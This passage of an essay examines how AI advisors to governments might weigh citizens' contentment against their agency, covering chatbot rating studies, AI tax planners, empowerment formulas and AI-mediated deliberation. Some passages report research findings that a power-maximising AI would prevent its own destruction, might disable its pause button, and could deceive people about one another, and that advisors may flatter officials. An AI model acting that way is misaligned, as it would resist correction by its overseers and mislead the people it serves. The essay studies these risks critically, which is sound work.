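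Sharma and colleagues checked whether people liked these conversations by using a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval was well below average where users had actually acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, and these users often expressed regret. But it was above average where users had come to believe something false. Approval therefore seems to fall only when people notice the harm.

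Developers often train chatbots using a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer, rather than directly on thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations that invited disempowering replies. Choosing the reply it scored highest, from as many as 32, barely changed the share of disempowering replies. This training signal was therefore less harmful than the thumbs-up ratings alone would suggest, but it didn't correct the problem.

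These results are correlations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply, and people who rate a chatbot may not be typical of its users. The data also come from one company's product, mostly from models since replaced.

A chatbot user chooses the product and rates it straight away, whereas people answering a life satisfaction survey rate their lives as a whole, perhaps months after a policy began. A national average that arrives a few times a year gives far too little feedback to train an AI advisor by trial and error, the way Williams and colleagues trained their model. An advisor could still learn from past surveys which policies tend to raise scores, but it would have few chances to discover new tricks for raising them.

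Two other kinds of rating are closer to a chat user's thumbs up. An automated public service can ask for a rating after every contact, which would give it thousands a day. Officials can also rate the briefings an AI advisor writes for them. These officials are the advisor's users, as the people in Sharma and colleagues' data were Claude's, and they may well prefer briefings that confirm what they already think. Three of the models that Pradhan and colleagues tested on policy questions already came close to writing such briefings. The evidence from chats therefore gives more reason to worry that an advisor will flatter ministers than that it will manipulate citizens.

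### Planners that set taxes

A government could avoid ratings altogether by writing a welfare function, a formula that turns the situations of many people into one number, and letting an AI search for policies that maximise it in a simulated economy. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, did this for income tax with a design that has two levels. At the lower level, four or ten simulated workers gather materials, trade and build houses. Each learns by trial and error to get as much utility as possible, according to the formula

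u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

where C is the worker's money, L is the work done and η sets how quickly extra money loses its value. At the upper level, a planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket every year and shares the revenue equally. It learns by trial and error which rates produce the most welfare.

The planner and the workers have to learn together, because workers change their behaviour when taxes change, and data from the old taxes can't show how. To keep the learning stable, the researchers first let the workers practise under random tax rates. Although the workers learned ways to reduce their tax bills, the planner still raised welfare.

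Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with no tax, a simplified version of US federal income tax, and a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. If a government gives no weight to extra spending by the very rich, Saez's top rate is

1 / (1 + a × e)

where a describes how thinly the highest incomes are spread and e is how strongly people's earnings respond to the share they keep. With a = 1.5, the top rate is 73% if e is 0.25 and 57% if e is 0.5, so a lot depends on how one thinks people will respond.

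In a one-step economy that met Saez's assumptions, the AI planner found almost the same tax rates as Saez's formula. In the richer simulation with four workers, it beat the formula by 8% on one welfare function and 12% on another. The project's first paper, also called *The AI Economist* (2020), tested the AI's taxes on human participants recruited online. The AI's taxes did about as well as Saez's on equality and productivity, and better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. So with the same people and the same taxes, whether the AI's taxes did better than Saez's depended on the welfare function.

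Because the utility formula is fixed, this planner can raise its score only by changing how much money workers have and how much they work, not by lowering their expectations or changing what they want. The drawback is that the researchers, rather than the workers, decided what makes a worker better off.

### Simulated citizens with opinions

Later projects replaced the formula-driven workers with language models playing people. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with incomes and backgrounds based on US census data, and used a language model to propose the taxes. In one version, a model also judged whether each worker was satisfied with the tax system. If not, the formula subtracted a penalty from the worker's utility, large enough that one badly set bracket would halve it. One simulated entrepreneur earning about $180,000 was satisfied because he kept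 68% of each extra dollar, above a target of 65%.

This reintroduces reported satisfaction, but the reports come from a language model rather than real people. In one example, a simulated worker's utility began about 30,000 units below what money and hours alone would give, and rose almost to that level as the planner adjusted the rates. At least part of the improvement came from the language model changing its verdict from dissatisfied to satisfied.

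The AI's taxes produced 93% more welfare than the US rates. A Saez schedule that the researchers tuned by testing nearby rates produced 114% more. The Saez schedule also did better than the AI's taxes in a simpler version with three tax brackets and purely rational workers.

The welfare function can increase when a worker becomes worse off. Karten and colleagues divide each worker's utility by the worker's income before tax, so that poorer people count for more. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 and has a utility of 10. Counting income in thousands, she adds 10/40 = 0.25 to welfare. If a tax rise makes her halve her hours, and her utility falls to 8, she adds 8/20 = 0.4, so the score rises even though she is worse off. Incomes before tax stayed stable in the experiments, so the planner apparently didn't exploit this flaw, but a stronger optimiser might.

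In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months, with language models as both taxpayers and planner. They scored each tax system by multiplying equality by productivity, and in the long run the AI's taxes scored higher than Saez's, the US rates and no tax. But they didn't tell the planner to maximise that score. They gave it recent figures for equality and productivity and asked it to "build a society that you consider best for society". The model put equality first, which helped its score. Inflation, which the score didn't include, settled at around 8%, higher than under Saez's taxes.

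Saez's formula thus lost in two of these simulations and won in the third. The researchers applied it differently and their simulated citizens behaved differently, so the results don't contradict each other. They also don't tell a finance ministry which taxes to choose. A case with two people shows how easily the ranking changes:

| | Low tax | High tax |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes after tax | $20,000 and $80,000 | $30,000 and $50,000 |
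| Total income | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Satisfaction, if it rises with the logarithm of income | 21.19 | 21.13 |
| Equality × total income | 0.4 × $100,000 = $40,000 | 0.75 × $80,000 = $60,000 |

A planner that maximises total income or satisfaction chooses the low tax. It chooses the high tax if it instead maximises income multiplied by equality, where equality is 1 minus the gap between the two incomes as a share of their total. Counting the poorer person's satisfaction twice also makes the high tax score higher, by 31.44 to 31.10.

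The result depends just as much on how the simulated citizens behave. If the richer person worked far less under the high tax, leaving the two with $18,000 and $40,000, equality times income would fall to $36,000 and the low tax would score higher on that measure too. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, stresses that such methods depend on accurate simulators and can settle on a poor policy without any warning sign. Zheng and colleagues explicitly warn against applying their results to a real economy.

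Karten and colleagues also let their workers vote each year on whether to keep or replace the planner. In a run with three workers, two of them repeatedly put each other in charge, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. The third worker could vote but could not challenge the taxes the other two chose. Pettit thinks a minority in this position is unfree.

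## How could agency be written into an AI's objective?

The welfare functions in those tax simulations included money, work and in one case satisfaction, but not whether workers could influence their taxes. An advisor that aims at agency needs an objective that includes this kind of influence. Researchers have proposed formulas for it, called empowerment measures, and AI companies have described related aims in prose.

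### How much a person can influence

The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed the best-known formula in 2005. They called it empowerment and described it as "how much control or influence" an agent has, a phrase that *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes. The formula is

E = max I(A; S)

where A is what a person does and S is what they observe afterwards. I(A; S) is the mutual information between the two, or how much an onlooker who saw only the result would learn about the action. This depends on how often the person takes each action, so the formula uses the mix of actions that makes it largest.

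Empowerment is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of outcomes a person can choose between. A woman with eight buttons that reliably do eight different things has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If all eight do the same thing, she has none. If she has two buttons and each produces the other's effect one time in ten, she has 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if both were reliable. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that the measure combines influence over the world with the ability to perceive that influence, so a change she never notices doesn't count.

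This score appeals to a government because nobody has to specify what people want. An advisor couldn't raise it by persuading citizens to want less.

But a measure that ignores what people want can reward useless choices. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways a robot could treat a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. In the first, the robot blocks all four goals but leaves the person seven switches that have nothing to do with them. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. In the second, the robot freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the goals. The person can reach one of the four at the first, second or third step, or never, which makes 13 possible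 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the first, and adding switches would widen the gap. The equivalent in public services is an online care account with dozens of settings for colours and alerts but no way to change the care.

That example is deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random situations without useless switches and compared empowerment with a measure based on whether people could attain their goals. The rank correlation was 0.58, which means the two measures ordered a pair of situations the same way about four times in five.

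Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examined how much an onlooker could learn about a person's goal from what happened. This measure fails in a different way, because an interface that gives people what they want 90% of the time scores 0.9 bits, and so does one with crossed wires that always gives them something else. A council that recorded everyone's wishes and then gave each person somebody else's choice could score very well. They conclude that only a measure of whether people can attain their goals guarantees anything about their power, though they don't claim that such a measure would be a safe objective by itself.

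Empowering one person can weaken another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examined 106 simulated layouts in which an AI assistant reduced a bystander's empowerment by maximising its user's. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained empowerment in 52% of the layouts and saw no significant change in the rest, but the user became worse at reaching goals. A government's decisions affect millions of people, so its advisor would need a better rule than a plain sum.

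### Power as the chance of attaining goals

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a formula that includes both missing parts, goals and a rule for aggregating across people. It builds the formula in four stages.

| Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|
| C | A person's chance of attaining one particular goal |
| I | That person's power, across all the goals they might have |
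| P | The power of a whole population at one time |
| L | The population's power over time |

A goal is any condition of the world that someone might want, such as living near a sister. The AI doesn't try to find out which goals a person really has. For each possible goal, it supposes that the person pursues it and estimates how likely they are to succeed, given how they and everyone else would probably behave. If the goal is already attained, C is 1. Otherwise

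C = γ × (the expected value of C one step later)

where γ is slightly less than 1, so that a goal counts for less the longer it takes. If γ is 0.95 a year and a woman has an 80% chance of moving near her sister in exactly three years, C is 0.95³ × 0.8 = 0.69.

A person's power combines these chances:

I = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

Suppose a disabled man might want to keep his present carer, change carers, move house or go back to work. If a personal budget guarantees that he could do any of the four, his power, ignoring discounting, is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If automatic support guarantees his present carer but gives him only an even chance of each of the others, his power is log₂ (1 + 3 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.81 bits.

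Squaring the chances gives more weight to reliable choices. Two certain goals are worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each are worth 0 bits, although the chances add up to 2 in both cases. Heitzig and Potham prove that the exponent must be greater than 1 for the formula to meet a set of conditions they consider reasonable, for example that adding an unattainable goal to the list changes nothing. They choose 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who can pick any of k outcomes gets log₂ k, and someone who faces the same k outcomes at random gets −log₂ k. With an exponent of 3, the man with automatic support would have 0.46 bits instead of 0.81.

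### Adding people together

The power of a population is

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

where ξ sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give −log₂ (0.25 + 0.25) = 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, they still have 4 bits between them, but P is −log₂ (0.125 + 0.5) = 0.68.

This reverses the result in Sen's case of the disabled person who gets less happiness from each pound. Suppose the number of goals people can attain rises in proportion to their income, and the disabled person can attain half as many per pound as the other person. A government dividing £60,000 between them would maximise P by giving the disabled person about £35,000 and the other person about £25,000, instead of Sen's £20,000 and £40,000.

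Heitzig and Potham also want to protect what they call a person's last bit of choice. With ξ = 1, reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 lowers the score by more than any gain to one other person who starts at 1 bit can raise it. In a large population, however, the protection is weak. If 145 people with 1 bit each gain a hundredth of a bit, their gains outweigh one person's loss of their last bit. For that loss to outweigh any possible gains to a million others, ξ would have to be about 20, and the score would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

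P also falls whenever the population grows. It is 2 for one person with 2 bits, but 1 for two such people. An advisor comparing policies that affect births or migration would therefore favour those that lead to fewer people, unless officials gave it a fixed list of citizens. Heitzig and Potham recognise that population ethics problems are likely to arise.

The last stage covers time and risk:

L = −log₂ E[(sum of γᵣᵗ × 2^(−ηP) over future times t)^ρ]

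E is the average over everything that might happen, and γᵣ is the AI's own discount on later years. Larger values of η penalise years in which people have little power, and larger values of ρ penalise uncertainty. With η and ρ both at 1 and no discounting, two years with P = 1 give an L of 0. A year with P = 2 followed by a year with P = 0 gives an L of −0.32, so the AI would choose the two years with P = 1.

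The AI chooses its actions at random, with higher-L actions more likely, rather than always taking the one with the highest L. It does this because the formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximized the score could do great damage to them. A minister would be unlikely to accept randomly chosen recommendations, but an advisor could serve part of the same purpose by treating options with nearly equal scores as tied.

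### What an AI with this objective would do

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version of the formula on a small grid with one robot and one simulated human. The human wanted to reach a square behind a locked door. The robot had no information about which square the human wanted to reach, and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

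Helpful behaviour can emerge without the robot guessing what the human wants, which is encouraging. But Klyubin's measure would probably also reward opening the door, since the human can then reach more places. The test also involves only one human, so it can't show how the formula divides power between people. The 2026 paper contains no new simulations.

Its predictions for simple cases are mathematical, and some of them suit public services well. The AI would limit the number of options it offered to people who make mistakes. If someone is about seven times as likely to choose the option they want as any particular alternative, the best menu has about six options. The AI would also ask people to confirm their instructions. For a fairly patient person who makes mistakes 10% of the time, the 2026 paper has the AI ask for confirmation once, while the 2025 paper had it ask twice. The answers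 differ because the earlier calculation didn't discount the first round of waiting, which shows how much can depend on a small detail.

Other predictions are less welcome. The AI would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. It might also disable the pause button. In one example, people have 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it, and the AI leaves the button working only if it expects them to press it less than about one time in eleven. Such an advisor would have a reason to resist if the government relying on it wanted to replace it.

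The objective can also reward deception. The 2025 paper describes two people who can each cooperate or act selfishly. If they know what to expect of each other, one acts selfishly and is certain to succeed, while the other cooperates and has a one-in-three chance. If the AI convinces each that the other will be selfish, both cooperate and each has a three-in-four chance. With ξ = 1, P is −3.3 when they know the truth and −1.8 when they are deceived. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the AI for leaving people with false beliefs about one another. That would help, but a large enough gain in power could still outweigh the penalty.

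### The model of citizens and the list of goals

To calculate C, the AI needs a model of how people would behave if they had each goal. Suppose the model assumes that disabled adults with a personal budget will often mismanage it, and so attain each of the four goals only 60% of the time. Their power is then log₂ (4 × 0.36) = 0.53 bits, less than the 0.81 bits they get from automatic support. If the model assumes 90%, their power is 1.70 bits. The budget gives them more power than automatic support only if the assumed rate is above 66%. An official with a low opinion of disabled people's competence could therefore end up with an advisor that takes choices away from them in order to increase their power, much as Mill made an exception for peoples he considered too backward for freedom.

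A council could collect better data, for example by checking how many people who tried to change carers succeeded within six months. But people who try are probably more capable or more determined than those who don't, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that records can't show how people would have done with goals they never pursued. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of people, and they call for independent experts to look for faults in the whole approach.

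The list of goals is just as easy to get wrong. If someone adds twelve goals to the original four, one for each dinner on the council's menu, and automatic support provides all twelve while the budget covers only six, then automatic support scores 3.78 bits and the budget 3.32. The only change is that the list now treats small differences between dinners as separate goals.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this risk of distortion and manipulation. One of their remedies is to drop the list and count every possible state of the world as a goal. That would take the choice of goals away from officials, but it would bring back the switchboard problem, because every arrangement of the useless switches would count as a goal. They also mention weighting goals by how likely people are to have them. This seems more promising for public policy, though it gives up the advantage of not having to know what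 people want.

### Appeals and elections

The formula counts an appeal to the extent that it improves people's chances. If a right of appeal raised each of the man's three uncertain chances under automatic support from 0.5 to 0.8, his power would rise from 0.81 to 1.55 bits. An advisor with this objective would have a reason to keep the appeal even if it did not increase satisfaction. An appeal that never succeeded would rightly add nothing.

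Pettit's slave with the kind master is a harder case. C depends on what other people will probably do, so if the AI expects the master never to interfere, the slave counts as having as much power as a free man. C is therefore closer to what Sen called effective power than to Pettit's freedom. An AI could get closer to Pettit's freedom by calculating C as if masters and officials did the worst thing the law allows. The 2025 paper does something similar for the AI's own behaviour by assuming that people expect the worst action the AI hasn't ruled out, which gives the AI a reason to make binding commitments. But the paper's final measure of power still depends on what the AI will probably do.

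The formula does much worse with elections. Suppose two parties are evenly matched, and a voter might want either to win. One vote almost never decides a national election, so each party has a 0.5 chance whichever one the voter supports. The voter's power is then log₂ (0.5² + 0.5²) = −1 bit. If one party abolishes elections and rules for good, the chances become 1 and 0, and the voter's power rises to log₂ (1² + 0²) = 0 bits. By this formula, abolishing elections increases every voter's power by one bit.

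A good model of society would partly correct this, since governments that face elections tend to treat people better, which improves people's chances of attaining other goals. But the formula would still count an open election as a disadvantage. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest, but don't develop, the idea of measuring what groups of people can attain together. A majority that acts together can choose either party, which is worth 1 bit, and it loses that bit if elections end. An advisor to a democratic government would need something like this measure.

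The size of a country is also a problem. With 54 million adults and 100 possible goals each, evaluating each policy requires 5.4 billion estimates of C, many of which depend on what other people do. Heitzig and Potham leave methods for large populations to a later paper. An advisor could estimate P from a sample, but surveys often miss the people with the least power, such as those in care homes and prisons, and P depends most on them.

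### Aims in prose

Developers mostly state the aims of today's chatbots in words. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness the foundation. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term wellbeing. It also says Claude should judge a bid for power partly by whether elections, courts and a free press can still check it. Aims written in prose can therefore mention contestation directly, which is hard to do with the formulas.

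A written objective can also leave open whose agency matters. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that an earlier version of the Model Spec told models to help users make their own best decisions and not to steer them with an agenda. When a model advises a government, its user is an official, so it could respect the official's freedom to choose while helping to design a service that gave disabled adults no choice.

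OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the October revision, gives a reason to leave such matters to users. OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. It wants them to follow instructions within set limits, because a model that decided which instructions to obey by its own idea of the public good would make OpenAI the judge of a very wide range of moral questions. This is a strong argument against a company in California deciding how Britain should weigh comfort against choice. It also means a ministry that wants an advisor to protect citizens' agency should say so in its own instructions instead of relying on the developer's.

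Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, doubt that instructions in ordinary prose are reliable enough to specify an AI's objective. In their example, a student asks a model that has been instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas without answering, and the word "helpful" doesn't specify which. If developers add "but be safe" after an accident, the model may start refusing all medical questions. People who contribute to such instructions also tend to offer slogans, which may express political loyalty more than what they care about in their own lives.

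An instruction to "respect citizens' agency" would have the same weakness. One model could interpret it as a reason to keep appeals, and another as a reason to cut services to make people self-reliant. A more specific instruction leaves less room for such conflicting interpretations. A department could tell its advisor to list, for every option, what the people affected can refuse, change and dispute, how long each takes, and what happens to them in the meantime. An official could check the list against the facts, although the instruction would cover only what its author had thought of.

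Edelman and colleagues don't want to go back to preferences either, since a record of what people choose doesn't show whether a choice came from a value, an addiction or social pressure. They propose "thick models of value", which set rules for what can count as a value and how values relate to one another, without prescribing which values people should hold. Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed one such method, in which a chatbot interviews people about what they pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice. When participants considered how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who was thinking about an abortion, the method identified criteria such as whether the reply was kind or supportive, rather than labels such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

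An advisor could learn from an interview like this whether a disabled woman asked for automatic support because she would rather spend her time on other things or because a past appeal humiliated her. She would gain much from a better appeals process only in the second case.

The weak point of Klingefjord's method is its rule for what counts as a value, which leaves out anything that is merely a means to something else. Someone applying that rule could exclude the right to appeal as a means to getting the correct amount of support, while Pettit would call it part of being free. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Jobst Heitzig, one of their co-authors, says in a separate paper with Potham that an approach based on values seems to require an AI to understand even more about the meaning of what people say and do. Heitzig and Potham's formula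 needs much less of that understanding, but as a result it has the trouble with dinners and elections.

### Combining the two aims

Suppose a government has nevertheless managed to estimate what three policies would do for both contentment, in WELLBYs, and people's power, in bits:

| Policy | WELLBYs | Bits of power |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 0.8 |
| B | 900 | 2.0 |
| C | 700 | 2.3 |

An advisor that maximises WELLBYs recommends A, and one that maximises power recommends C. Each ignores the other measure, so the second would give up 200 WELLBYs to gain 0.3 bits of power, or even 0.01 bits.

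A floor avoids this by setting a minimum for one aim, and the advisor then maximises the other among the policies that meet it. With a floor of 1.5 bits, the advisor rules out A and recommends B, which has more WELLBYs than C. The recommendation depends on the level of the floor. At 0.5 bits it would be A, and at 2.1 bits it would be C. The advisor would reject even a policy worth 5,000 WELLBYs if it fell a hundredth of a bit short of the floor.

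Heitzig and Potham suggest a less arbitrary minimum, which would let an AI pursue some other aim as long as it expected people's long-term power to be no lower than if they kept their present power forever. This suits governments that want to guard against gradual losses of power. But it protects very little where people have little power to begin with, and in some situations, such as an epidemic, no available option may meet it.

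A weighted sum instead puts a value on each bit, w, and adds it to the WELLBYs:

score = WELLBYs + w × bits

Policy A scores highest if a bit is worth less than 250 WELLBYs, B if it is worth between 250 and about 667, and C if it is worth more. At £13,000 per WELLBY, a minister who chooses B is in effect valuing a bit at between £3.25 million and about £8.7 million. Any choice among these policies implies a price on freedom, and the calculation makes that price explicit, though many people will dislike setting one.

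Errors in the estimates would move the boundaries. If C's power were 2.1 bits, C would win only if a bit were worth more than 2,000 WELLBYs. Adding the two columns may also count some benefits twice, because part of what people gain from having more power could already appear in their satisfaction.

Floors and weighted sums can also lead to different recommendations about compromises. Suppose officials add policy D, with 1,000 WELLBYs and 1.5 bits. An advisor with a floor of 1.5 bits would recommend D over B. An advisor with a weighted sum would never recommend D, because D beats A only if a bit is worth more than about 286 WELLBYs, and beats B only if a bit is worth less than 200. A government that likes moderate compromises may therefore be unable to get them from a weighted sum.

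Both methods give every bit the same value, whatever its source, so neither can protect a particular right. If A's loss of power comes from abolishing appeals, enough extra choice of carers and dinners could make up for it. Rawls thought a government shouldn't trade basic rights for other gains. Someone who agrees would have to write the right of appeal into the objective as a separate condition that every option must meet.

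The advisor could also make no recommendation. It would estimate each option's effects on both aims and leave the choice to the minister. It could still drop any option that was worse than another on both aims, such as one with 600 WELLBYs and 1.5 bits, since that option would be the worse choice whatever a bit is worth. It could add that A is better if a bit is worth less than 250 WELLBYs, without saying whether it is. The minister would be responsible for the judgement, and Parliament could ask for the reasons.

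This design also gives an AI less to exploit, since it has no single score to push up. But it doesn't make the advisor neutral, because someone still has to choose the options, their order and the effects to estimate. If the advisor reports the right of appeal only as a fraction of a bit, a busy minister may not notice that policy A abolishes it, so the advisor should also describe such losses in words beside the numbers.

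The design also cannot work for systems that act without an official. If software makes 10,000 decisions a day about the support people receive, no minister can weigh each one, so the software needs a rule. The minister can still choose that rule from a list of alternatives in the same way. People who lose out under the rule will need a way to reach a person who can override it.

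## How can citizens set the aim and challenge the advice?

Any way of combining contentment and agency requires somebody to choose a weight, a minimum or a list of rights that nothing can outweigh. A minister can make that choice for citizens, but citizens could also have a direct say. They also need some way to object when the result is wrong for them.

People affected by an algorithm have occasionally changed its aim. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives the example of the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. In the early 2000s, critics asked whether the rules were unfair to older people and gave too little weight to medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a new algorithm that weighs ten factors replaced the old rules. The process took more than a decade, which is too slow for most policies. Researchers have since tried to speed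 up such consultations with AI. Their systems differ in how much people decide for themselves and how much the AI predicts on their behalf.

### A rule designed to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), people played an investment game online in groups of four. Each round, one player received 10 coins, and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. Players could keep their coins or pay some into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

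The rule matters because it affects how much people contribute. Suppose one player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and all four contribute everything. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6. If the rule divides it equally, each player gets 6.4, so the richest ends up with less than the original 10 and will probably stop contributing. If the rule divides it in proportion to what each player contributed, the richest gets 16 and the others get 3.2 each, which widens the gap. A compromise is to pay people according to the share of their own coins that they contribute.

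Koster and colleagues, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, used an AI to search for the rule that would win the most votes. They trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had invested and voted, and the AI tried out rules on these simulated players. It settled on a rule close to the compromise, except that players who contributed less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back. New players then played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which to use in a final game for money. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal division, 60.8% against payment in proportion and 54.5% against the compromise. The researchers also trained 61 people for about an hour to divide the fund, paying them £2 for each vote they won, and 63.3% of players preferred the AI's rule to the way these people divided it.

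The players had a real but narrow choice. They had lived under both rules, and their votes affected what they earned. But they couldn't propose a rule, argue with one another or appeal against a payout, and the AI had designed its rule using models of people. Three poorer players could also outvote one richer player every time. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of majority tyranny and suggest that the AI's objective include protections for minorities, as laws often do. They present the method as a research tool and reject "AI government".

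### Drafting common ground

The Habermas Machine, another DeepMind system, lets people explain what they want. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach agreement through free and reasoned discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the drafts that did best. The members then ranked those drafts themselves and criticised the winner, which the system revised.

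When groups compared the AI's statements with those of human mediators, they preferred the AI's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Groups also became less divided. In one set, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, whereas people who only read each other's opinions moved no closer together. The revised statements gave minorities slightly more weight than their numbers alone would have. In an online assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while opinion on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no expert evidence, so its members could have agreed on something ill-informed.

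These people exercised more agency than the players in the investment game, because they gave reasons and could send a draft back. But their votes didn't change any policy, and they could choose only among drafts that had survived the simulated election. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write standard English. If so, drafts those people would have liked may never reach them.

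Agreement is a questionable target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas never meant discussion to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's autonomy. A statement everyone accepts can also be too vague to instruct an advisor. If disabled adults and taxpayers agree that support should be fair and efficient, the advisor could still recommend either automatic support or a personal budget. A minister would learn more from a clear account of where the two groups disagree.

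### Agents that speak for people

Both systems need people's time, which limits how many questions they can consider, so some researchers have AI agents take part on people's behalf. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and joins later discussions on its own. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 notes-only opinions began with the same four words. Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Some of the rest were probably happy with what their agent had written, and others probably never read it. This is very close to modelling people and giving them a right to object.

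Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested what people think of AI agents that speak for them. In their study, 746 American adults helped divide budgets for AI safety among four priorities, using three methods. They joined a discussion themselves, sent an agent to speak for them after a short interview, or gave an interview to a single AI that then wrote the budget alone. The other members of each discussion were AI agents playing invented people. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when people joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when they sent an agent and 6.1 when the single AI wrote the budget.

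Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, and they rated the process about as fair as speaking for themselves. But most still preferred to speak for themselves. One wrote that they had "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent "was steamrolled". Four in five were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

Their worry was reasonable, because in separate experiments with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent's influence depended on its instructions. Across 6,000 discussions, the final budget was 6.2 percentage points closer to a person's wishes if they had an agent in the group than if they didn't. Every ten extra words per message brought the budget another 0.36 points closer, so writing 100 words at a time instead of 5 brought it about 3.4 points closer, more than half the effect of having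 an agent at all. Agents also gained influence by being less cooperative. This system would therefore give people who know how to instruct an agent the same advantage that confident, talkative people already have in ordinary meetings.

Anthis and colleagues calculate that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and speaking in person. That figure doesn't measure how much of people's influence the agents preserved. People who spoke for themselves also changed their own budgets more, so those who sent an agent missed some of what a discussion is for. If a government judged its consultations by people's satisfaction, contentment would become the aim of a process meant to give citizens control.

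### Whose preferences go into the average

Even a government that measures public opinion perfectly can override the people a policy affects. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people whether they would rather have a welfare claim decided by a public servant or by an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more claims. On average, the 1,462 participants in the United Kingdom study would accept a wrongful rejection rate about five percentage points higher to get a decision one week sooner. In the United States the figure was 2.4 points.

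People who were claiming benefits were less willing than other people to let the AI decide, by about 6 points in both countries on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Even a difference this small can reverse a decision. Suppose the 80% of the public who don't claim benefits average 52 on this scale, and the 20% who do average 46. The overall average is 50.8, so a government that followed it would introduce the AI, even though the people whose claims it would decide prefer a public servant.

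A further study, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems, suggests that the difference comes from how much each group values speed. Claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did, while both groups cared about wrongful rejections to a similar degree.

A government has to ask claimants themselves whether they would accept the AI, rather than ask everyone else to imagine being a claimant. In the British study, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 4.2 points, even when they could earn money for accurate guesses. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by less than one point. After asking claimants, the government still has to decide how much extra weight their answers deserve, which it can't learn from the survey.

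Dong and colleagues also told some of the British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant if the AI rejected them. These participants believed the claim, but it made no significant difference to their preferences. An advisor that based its aim on this survey would give appeals almost no weight. People may not think much about appeals until they need one, as tens of thousands of parents in the Netherlands did.

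### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

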